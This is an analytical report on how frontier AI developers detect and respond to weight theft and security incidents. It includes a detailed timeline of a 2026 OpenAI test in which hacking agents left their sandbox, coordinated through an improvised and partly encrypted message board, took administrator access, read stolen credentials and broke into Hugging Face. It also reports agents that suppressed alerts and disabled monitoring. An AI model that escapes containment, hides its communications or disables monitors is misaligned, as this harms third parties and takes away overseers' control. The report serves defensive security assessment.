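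Anthropic has at least been open about changing its plans. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project on isolated networks, which would make it much harder to send model weights out. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September and doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much isolation would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the accompanying physical security.

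### Slow discovery, fast containment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to a security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the report lists ten controls on the model weights, including limits on outgoing data and central monitoring for anomalies. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the monitoring is one of them.

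The same report also gives a measured response time, which is rarer. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights. But it learned from an outside tip in April 2026, when the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

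In the timing condition, the 90 minutes would cover deciding and containing, and the weeks would count as detection time. Even a 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry 1.5 terabytes in two weeks. Withdrawing a key from a few contractors is also an easier decision than stopping a training run, so the 90 minutes may overstate how quickly the company would act when the decision is harder.

Two other cases came to light in similar ways. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and staff found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it because its monitoring hadn't recorded the agents. Staff wouldn't notice a copied checkpoint this way, because copying doesn't remove anything.

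In the other case, Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from US Representative Casar's office that cites Anthropic's own account. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

These three cases probably make Anthropic's detection look worse than it is. An intrusion that an alert stopped in ten minutes might never be reported publicly, and Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than contractors' accounts or test records. Still, the company's monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of the three cases.

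### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other developers

OpenAI's framework defines a "High" security standard and leaves a stricter "Critical" one for later. AI Lab Watch considers the themes of the High standard reasonable but too vague to check, because OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the standard should stop. OpenAI commits to publishing a summary of findings and key metrics from its security audits. If the summary included detection and response times, this would be among the most useful commitments any developer has made. AI Lab Watch doubts that OpenAI will follow through, because it has ignored similar commitments before.

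For models with dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind recommends "security controls and detections" that generally match the second to fourth levels of RAND's security scale. These levels give readers some idea of what to expect, such as automatic alerts for unusual traffic from the third level up. AI Lab Watch objects that Google DeepMind provides no details and repeatedly calls these levels recommendations.

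The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, surveyed the companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked how far they had implemented their frameworks. OpenAI answered that implementation was in progress, while Anthropic and Meta said they had "substantially implemented" theirs. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented everything its framework requires for the risks it has detected. But that framework requires more security only as models become more dangerous, so "fully implemented" could mean little more than RAND's second security level.

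xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the nine companies the index covers. For these three, METR's count establishes that their policies address weight security, but it is a count of topics and doesn't measure what the companies would do after an alert.

The main Chinese developers have published less. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Chinese rules require them to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities, but this wouldn't help anyone detect a theft of model weights. All three have publicly released the weights of many of their models, so theft matters mainly for the models whose weights they haven't released.

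### A survey question about emergencies

The survey also asked which parts of an "AI emergency response capability" each company had put in place. The options were:

- the ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year
- the ability to restrict a model's capabilities quickly, also with a test
- at least one full live drill in the past year
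- a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster
- a 24-hour contact arrangement with government agencies

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had claimed all of these capabilities, which the institute listed as seven because it counted the two tests separately. OpenAI answered in prose, describing formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. It also said it had rolled back GPT-4o after an update made the model overly flattering.

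The summer 2026 survey brought little that was new.

| Company | Answer in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Every option |
| OpenAI | Prose, close to its earlier answer |
| Anthropic | Links to its policy, its compliance framework and its transparency page |
| Google DeepMind | The published table shows no answer |
| Meta | The published table shows no answer |

Z.ai's two answers may rest on the same exercise, since a drill in August 2025 would have fallen within the past year on both occasions. Z.ai gave no date, scenario or response time, and ticking a box takes no effort. OpenAI's account of a real rollback is better evidence, though only of the ability to roll back a model, because users saw the model change.

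More importantly, the question concerns AI safety emergencies, such as a model that behaves dangerously after release. Rolling back a model doesn't affect a stolen copy. The duty roster, the incident commander and the government contacts would help in a theft only if they also cover security incidents. Many companies have separate teams for product safety and security, and a drill for one wouldn't test the other. A company could therefore truthfully report having all these measures without ever having practised its response to stolen weights.

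### How raters score the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to criteria that no company could meet.

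The assessment's closest category to weight theft is "risk treatment", where the median score was 21%. That category covers security against theft, but also safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak protection of weights. Two other findings are more relevant to incident response. Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, and it is unclear who has the final say. A gap of that kind delayed the responders by half an hour in the Friday-night exercise.

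The Future of Life Institute uses expert judgement instead of a points system. For the summer 2026 index, it gave seven specialists evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators. They graded each company in the areas they knew, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
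| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The panel gave Z.ai a D- despite its full set of ticks, so it didn't treat the ticks as proof of good preparation. The panel also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives.

Anthropic leads both ratings, but they aren't independent. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and the institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. The ratings also assess different versions of Anthropic's policy, since the 34% score predates the February 2026 rewrite.

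Neither rating measures readiness for weight theft, so a company could get a B- for its frameworks and still leave a security alert unread all night. Stelling and colleagues score whether a company has made a commitment, and warn that the commitment may not match what the company does. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume their official reports are true.

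### Do developers plan to secure their weights at all?

AI Lab Watch makes the broader criticism that developers plan only for RAND's third or fourth security level, even once their models can greatly speed up AI research. If a rival can steal such a model immediately, the developer can't slow down for safety without being overtaken. Waiting until the danger is obvious would be too late, because reaching the fifth level probably takes at least a couple of years.

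The project concedes that the fifth level would slow a company down, so a developer that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. It therefore asks developers to state publicly what security they would want if competition weren't a concern, and to admit when they fall short. Its cost and time estimates come from conversations with security specialists, and it describes them as impressions. The argument about lead time is still persuasive, because lead time is also why the SL5 Task Force began with buildings and hardware.

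Anthropic's rewritten policy partly meets this request. The company now states a recommended security level separately from its own plans and gives competition as the reason for the difference. But the level it recommends is still RAND's fourth, and the policy makes the gap more visible without closing it. Developers expect to hold weights that the most capable states could steal, so their incident response will need to be able to detect such a theft even when they can't prevent it.

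### How much secrecy is reasonable?

When asked for more detail, developers reply that it would help attackers. Anthropic says it redacted parts of its roadmap partly to avoid giving attackers "too much information about our current protections". This is a good reason to withhold alert rules, the traffic level that triggers an investigation, or the six caveats in the risk report. But an intruder would learn almost nothing from the date of the last theft drill, or from whether someone with authority to stop a training run is on duty every night, so it is a poor reason to withhold those. A company should keep the on-duty person's name private, since an attacker might try to bribe or distract them, but it can publish the role.

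Secrecy also hurts well-prepared companies, because outsiders can't tell them from unprepared ones. AI Lab Watch points out that a developer can't easily demonstrate its security even if it wants to, so competitors suspect one another of cutting corners.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, have signed an agreement to share some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. It covers vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities, and threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models, so a developer could use it to warn the others about an attempted theft. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used, and found no visible evidence that xAI shares such information with other companies. Private warnings may help protect competitors, but they give the public no evidence of a developer's readiness.

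Anthropic's policy also has outside reviewers read the risk reports with almost nothing redacted and comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified. The company must hold such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, although its oversight trust can request one at other times. If none of the six caveats concerned monitoring, a reviewer could usefully tell the public so without revealing much to an attacker.

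Without such checks, nearly everything in these documents is assertion, the weakest grade of evidence. Admissions deserve more trust than other claims because a company gains little from inventing a weakness. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that it can't meet the standard needed to defend against nation-state attackers with new exploits, and said no other frontier developer can either. This is strong evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about its competitors, since Anthropic can't see inside their systems.

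## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident show?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. There is no public sign that they copied any model weights.

Performance in a real incident is the strongest grade of evidence for readiness. OpenAI published the times of its alerts and many of its decisions, but it chose what to include. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour but concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI is therefore outsiders' only source for most of the response times. The times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

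### From the first sighting to the shutdown

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, virtual machines meant to isolate them from other systems and often from the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal package server. In May, agents began leaving one another notes on this server, and by May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next.

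At 20:15 on June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

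The activity continued for another week and overloaded the server late on July 4. While restoring it, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

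They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. At 08:46 on July 13 they also regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI didn't respond for six days. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover what was happening fired at 12:03 on July 19 and flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Before they stopped the runs, agents had read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

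On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

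| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access, June 26, 20:15 | Responders open a security incident, July 5, 19:50 | 8 days 23 hours 35 minutes |
| Rebuilt server comes online, July 6, 01:16 | Agents reach the internet again, July 8, 00:06 | 1 day 22 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents regain administrator access, July 13, 08:46 | Decisive alert, July 19, 12:03 | 6 days 3 hours 17 minutes |
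| Decisive alert, July 19, 12:03 | Agents read 956 secrets, 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Decisive alert, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| An agent creates an administrator account, July 19, 16:48 | Responders delete it, July 20, 00:55 | 8 hours 7 minutes |

Much of the damage on July 19 came after the alert. Agents read the secrets and, at 15:59, took full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders could have prevented both by stopping the runs within two hours, assuming the agents responsible belonged to those runs.

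All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends (Saturday, June 27; Sunday, July 5; and Sunday, July 19), and the decisive one fired at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco. OpenAI doesn't blame staffing for any of the delay, and it may have had people working in other time zones, but an assessor should ask who was on duty when each alert fired.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion more than five days before OpenAI's decisive alert, although the agents were OpenAI's own. It detected the compromise when its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several signals. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", according to the company's July 27 timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, after the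 security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

OpenAI's record puts the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. Detection, decision and containment together took the next 57 hours and 36 minutes, and the July 16 disclosure doesn't break that time down. According to the disclosure, a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

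Two and a half days is short compared with Mandiant's 14-day median, but the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling parts of several clusters.

The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 02:28 on July 9 and the cut-off on July 13, according to the timeline summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is about 160 actions an hour. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). A human intruder might have used the same weaknesses, but the company concluded that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison, 2026).

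The reconstruction depended partly on luck, because the agents left logs on the outside machine they had worked from, an application that a customer ran at the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face recovered some of these logs while it was stopping the intrusion and matched them with its own. The combined logs helped Hugging Face conclude that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests. A careful attacker would delete such logs or keep them out of reach, leaving investigators with only the victim's records.

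### When commercial models refuse to help

Safety filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the attack. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model also helped decipher most of the messages the agents had encrypted.

OpenAI had run its agents with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do, so the attacking models faced fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face tried to use for its defence. Hugging Face was careful not to treat this as an argument against filters, and it doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals.

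OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber-capable models. This is a reasonable remedy for companies that join before an attack, but a company that applies during one has to wait for approval while the intruder keeps working. Even if a frontier developer uses its own model, its cloud provider and outside investigators may depend on a commercial one, so a drill should check that everyone's tools will process real attack data.

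### Which parts of the response failed?

Detection sometimes worked. In late May a team saw the forbidden activity, and on June 27 a tool raised an alert and responders traced its cause within the test environment. The clearest failure of detection came in July, when agents regained administrator access and OpenAI took six days to notice. The company already had software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

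IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes security practitioner Jake Williams, who faults OpenAI for adding no monitoring after it learned that agents were exploiting the package server. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's list of repairs from July 5 and 6 supports the factual part of his criticism. Staff removed shared credentials, blocked known routes and restricted requests, but the list includes no new alert for a second compromise.

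The June 27 decision was a failure of triage. Responders correctly identified what was happening but judged that it could continue. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the scanning may have looked like part of the test. In *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that staff looked at how much damage the activity had caused when they should have asked whether it revealed a fundamental fault. This seems right. Although the scanning had done little visible harm, agents that could exchange messages had already defeated an isolation measure that the test's safety depended on.

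OpenAI also failed to escalate what its staff knew. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They dealt with a compromised server, and the tests restarted two days later with agents that had learned during training to use such a channel. Mowshowitz considers the failure to escalate by far the worst, because several people had the vital information and none of it reached the leaders. A better detection tool wouldn't have helped unless its alerts went to someone who understood them and had the power to act.

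There is less evidence about who had the authority to stop or restart the run. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against a stop, but doesn't say who made the decision, whether the staff could have stopped the run themselves, or who approved the restart on July 7. Its promise of clearer rules on who can stop and restart a run suggests that the old ones were inadequate. On July 19, staff may have spent some of the five and a half hours waiting for permission, but the published record doesn't show when someone opened the alert, judged it or gave the order. The dummy-checkpoint test described earlier would record each of these times.

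A fifth problem was communication between the two companies. On July 17 OpenAI, thinking it might be a victim, asked Hugging Face about the breach. If Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server, and the two companies had compared technical evidence that day, OpenAI could have learned of its own involvement two days before agents read the 956 secrets.

### Would OpenAI respond faster now?

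OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. The most severe alerts page someone on duty at any hour, and responders can stop the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

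If the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, a pause would come an hour after the flag. On July 19 that would have been 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. This comparison makes the new system look better than it is, because the published goal applies to monitors of models' reasoning and the July 19 alert came from an ordinary security tool. The goal also measures time only from the monitor's flag, so it does not cover the six days before the alert.

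The rule on pausing is probably the more important change. In June, staff let the run continue after confirming that the alert was real. Under the new rule, confirmation would be a reason to pause if the company classed the alert as severe enough to page someone. OpenAI is still developing the framework that will define which behaviour requires escalation, and a badly chosen threshold could still let runs continue after staff confirm an alert.

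According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has publicly tested this claim, which is based on a review of old records. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company used hindsight to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. Success on the same incident is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and paging the security team doesn't guarantee that it would have stopped the agents.

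A better test would be run on a weekend, without warning the people on duty, and would use misbehaviour that the monitor's designers hadn't seen. OpenAI says it will use automated probes and decoys to check its controls, which could supply such evidence if it published the times. One reason for caution is that, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

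The other reforms include a common monitoring standard across research systems, tools to stop a whole class of tests at once, and a protocol that names the teams involved and who may pause, isolate or restart a system. On paper, these reforms address the failures well, but in August OpenAI described several of them as work in progress. The reported changes are consistent with OpenAI having learned from its mistakes, but the evidence that it would now respond in time is still mostly assertion.

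### OpenAI's explanation, its critics and California

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. It also says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may require several specialist teams. CyberScoop reports that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

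This helps to explain why nobody foresaw the message board, but it explains less about June 27, when responders had already identified the board and a route into the network. Even a team that knew nothing about alignment could have treated unauthorised movement across a network as a security incident. OpenAI partly concedes this. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Mowshowitz objects to the weaker wording and to the lack of any account of what OpenAI's employees were thinking. Without that account, outsiders can't tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or willingness to interrupt research.

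He also points out that OpenAI noticed only because agents attacked its own systems. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found out much later or never. "Never" is probably too strong, because Hugging Face had enough evidence that it might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI would have learned of the intrusion from a victim.

Jessica Hebenstreit, another practitioner quoted by IANS, complains that OpenAI tells other defenders to learn from the incident without explaining what they should do. IANS itself gives more practical advice. It recommends deciding beforehand what kinds of unexpected agent behaviour count as an incident, and investigating before restoring access. OpenAI went against the second recommendation when it restarted the tests on July 7 without understanding how the agents had been communicating.

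On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignoring signs of their escape and deceiving the public about its safeguards. It argues that these practices break the state's unfair-competition law and make the company a public nuisance. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office about more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

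California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. That makes the problem look common, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what OpenAI's staff did after they saw the warnings.

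No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal messages that show who made the June 27 and July 7 decisions, which would be much better evidence about authority than anything now public. The suit could also discourage other developers from publishing their own timelines, since a frank record of missed alerts helps anyone who wants to sue. Developers would have less reason to hide their records if the law required a timeline after every serious incident.

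### Would the same failures let a thief take the weights?

The response to an outsider stealing weights would depend on many of the same people and procedures. Responders would still have to judge an ambiguous alert, tell the right leader and find someone who could order a stop. With delays as long as those in this incident, a thief could copy much or all of a one-terabyte checkpoint. At 10 megabits per second, the thief could copy about 97% of it in the nine days between the first compromise and the opening of an incident, and about 66% in the six-day gap. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief could copy it two and a half times in the five and a half hours between the last alert and the first stop.

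These figures apply to a package server and a research cluster. OpenAI may monitor the storage that holds its weights much more closely, but the incident didn't test that monitoring. The only large transfer whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte dataset that agents brought into its systems. A stolen one-terabyte checkpoint would be almost 1,400 times bigger and would be leaving those systems. OpenAI also doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets could have opened its weight storage, which is the most important thing for an assessor to find out about July 19.

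The clean-up gives more direct evidence about weights. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models were shut down and the weights were locked. On July 29, they found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. After a theft, responders need to know immediately where every copy is and who can access it. The six-day delay suggests that OpenAI's inventory was incomplete, at least for research models.

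In some ways the agents were harder to stop than an outside thief would be. They started inside the company with working credentials and could make a huge number of attempts, whereas an outside thief has to break in first, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Responders could also explain suspicious activity as part of the hacking test. They wouldn't have that explanation for someone sending a checkpoint to an unfamiliar address, though they might mistake the theft for a scheduled transfer.

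In other ways the agents were easier to catch than a spy would be. They overloaded a server, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A spy would try to avoid such an obvious disruption and to deceive the reviewers. Stopping a test is also much cheaper than stopping a training run that uses thousands of rented chips, so it is worrying that what should have been the easier decision took five and a half hours.

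Not all of the reforms carry over either. Software that scans a model's reasoning can help if one of OpenAI's own models tries to copy weights, but not against a human thief or an AI model that the thief runs elsewhere, because the software has no access to their reasoning. Against an outsider, OpenAI would have to rely on its tighter limits on outgoing connections, its new detection of unusual data volumes, and its rules on who may stop what. An assessor should therefore ask whether the 30-minute rule also covers alerts from ordinary security tools, since one of those tools produced the alert on July 19.

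## What do other breaches and insider thefts show?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence about AI's risks as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That is especially true of weight theft. Apart from the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted, the best-documented losses at AI companies involve design documents, source code and unauthorised use of a model, and none is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. These cases still show how AI companies discover a loss, how long that takes and what they can prove from their records afterwards.

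### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres and had permission to read confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded Google's files to a personal account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. Google logged certain transfers out of its network and used both software and analysts to look for suspicious access, but it didn't detect these uploads at the time.

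On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second account, and Google noticed. By December 8 an investigator had questioned him. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the more than 500 files he had uploaded earlier or the AI company he had founded in Shanghai.

On December 14, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the Shanghai company's chief executive. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before the flight.

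| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First upload, May 21, 2022 | Google finds the early uploads, December 29, 2023 | 587 days |
| Last of the early uploads, May 2, 2023 | Google finds them, December 29, 2023 | 241 days |
| Upload to the second account, December 2, 2023 | Google questions Ding, December 8 | 6 days |
| Google questions Ding, December 8 | Google finds the early uploads, December 29 | 21 days |

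The last interval is the most troubling for a responder because Google had the evidence throughout. A search of Ding's history on December 8 would have found the early uploads while he was still an employee with no flight booked. The delay also gave him time to download the stolen files to his own computer. Evidence at the trial showed that he did so less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. By then he had already stated that he had deleted everything. When an alert exposes one unauthorised transfer, investigators should check everything else the account has sent before they accept an explanation.

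Google could make the search only because it had kept records for at least 19 months. With 90-day retention, its logs on December 29 would have gone back only to September 30, almost five months after the last of the early uploads. Google would then have had to wait for the FBI, which found the files when it searched Ding's accounts in mid-January.

However, badge records showed Ding in his US office on days when he was in China, and Google discovered this only when its investigators watched the camera footage. One of Google's automatic checks compared badge locations with login locations, and such a check fails if the badge data is false.

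Prosecutors later raised their count to more than 1,000 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge upheld the theft counts in August but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding received a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The verdict makes the copying well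 established, but the dates of Google's response come from the indictment, and the jury didn't have to decide how quickly Google had acted.

Google could notice a theft of weights in far less than 587 days. The trial evidence covered a little over 2,000 pages of documents, which is so little data that an alert for unusually large transfers could miss it and still catch a one-terabyte checkpoint within minutes. File size has little to do with the 21 days, however, which measure how far Google looked after it already had a suspect.

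### xAI's routine review

In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of fraud, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a confidentiality agreement and unlawfully accessing data. Li allegedly copied confidential files to his own devices on July 25 and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI due to start on August 19. xAI found the copying on August 11 during a routine review of its security software's logs. These dates come from Bloomberg Government's summary of the complaint, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

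xAI noticed the theft after 17 days, without outside help, which is much better than Google's first result. But apparently no alert led anyone to look, so the delay depended on when the next review was due. A company that reviews its logs once a month will find thefts about 15 days late on average. Copying one terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes just over nine days, so a monthly review would usually come after the copy had finished. Reviewing an employee's recent transfers on the day they resign would cost little, and in Li's case it would have cut the delay to three days.

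xAI also alleges that Li deleted browser history and system logs, and that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document during meetings on August 14 and 15, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. If the first allegation is true, enough of the record survived for the review to work. Central log storage also guards against this kind of deletion if machines send their logs there at once, and companies can set an alert for logs that stop unexpectedly.

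In a later complaint against OpenAI, xAI alleges that Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal accounts and then opened those accounts from OpenAI's network, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*. These are one competitor's allegations about another, but they point to a problem any victim would face. The best evidence of where stolen files went may be in the logs of a company that doesn't want to share them.

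### Intrusions and lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Less is publicly known about intrusions by outsiders than about the two insider cases. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on how developers protect the models they use internally. Engineers may discuss a model's architecture in such messages, and those details could help someone who has stolen the model's weights run it.

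The malicious software library that reached OpenAI in March 2026 was a supply-chain compromise, in which attackers tamper with software that their victims install. OpenAI published its statement ten days after its app-signing process ran the library, so it noticed within ten days. This kind of attack hits many companies at once, so someone else may well notice it first. Each victim's speed then depends partly on how soon it hears the news and can check whether it installed the bad version.

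Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access. This may be the same incident as the misuse by contractors that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip that month and contained within 90 minutes, so an assessor should check before counting them as two failures.

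*Closing the AI Security Gap* takes these lapses as proof of "a low baseline security posture". They are fair evidence of carelessness with websites, code releases and contractors' accounts, but weaker evidence about the storage that holds weights, which Anthropic guards with limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval. Someone who reaches a model through an account can use it until the company closes the account, but doesn't have a copy. The article also rates frontier developers' security as broadly equal to RAND's third level, without explaining how it arrived at that rating.

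Attackers can also get in using leaked secrets. The security company Wiz reported in 2025 that it had found secrets leaked by AI companies and that some of its warnings went unanswered. Wiz has a commercial interest in this finding, because it gains customers when companies worry about such leaks. The unanswered warnings are more interesting than the leaks, because warnings from outsiders are one of the main ways victims learn of a breach. With the agreement of a company's leadership, an assessor without inside access can test this by sending a realistic warning to the company's public security address on a Saturday and timing the reply.

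### The wider record

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) provides a larger sample. The median dwell time in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The report attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. The median was 122 days for each. The IT workers are the closest match in Mandiant's figures to a planted employee at an AI developer. xAI's alleged 17 days is close to the overall median, while Google's 587 days is almost five times the 122-day median.

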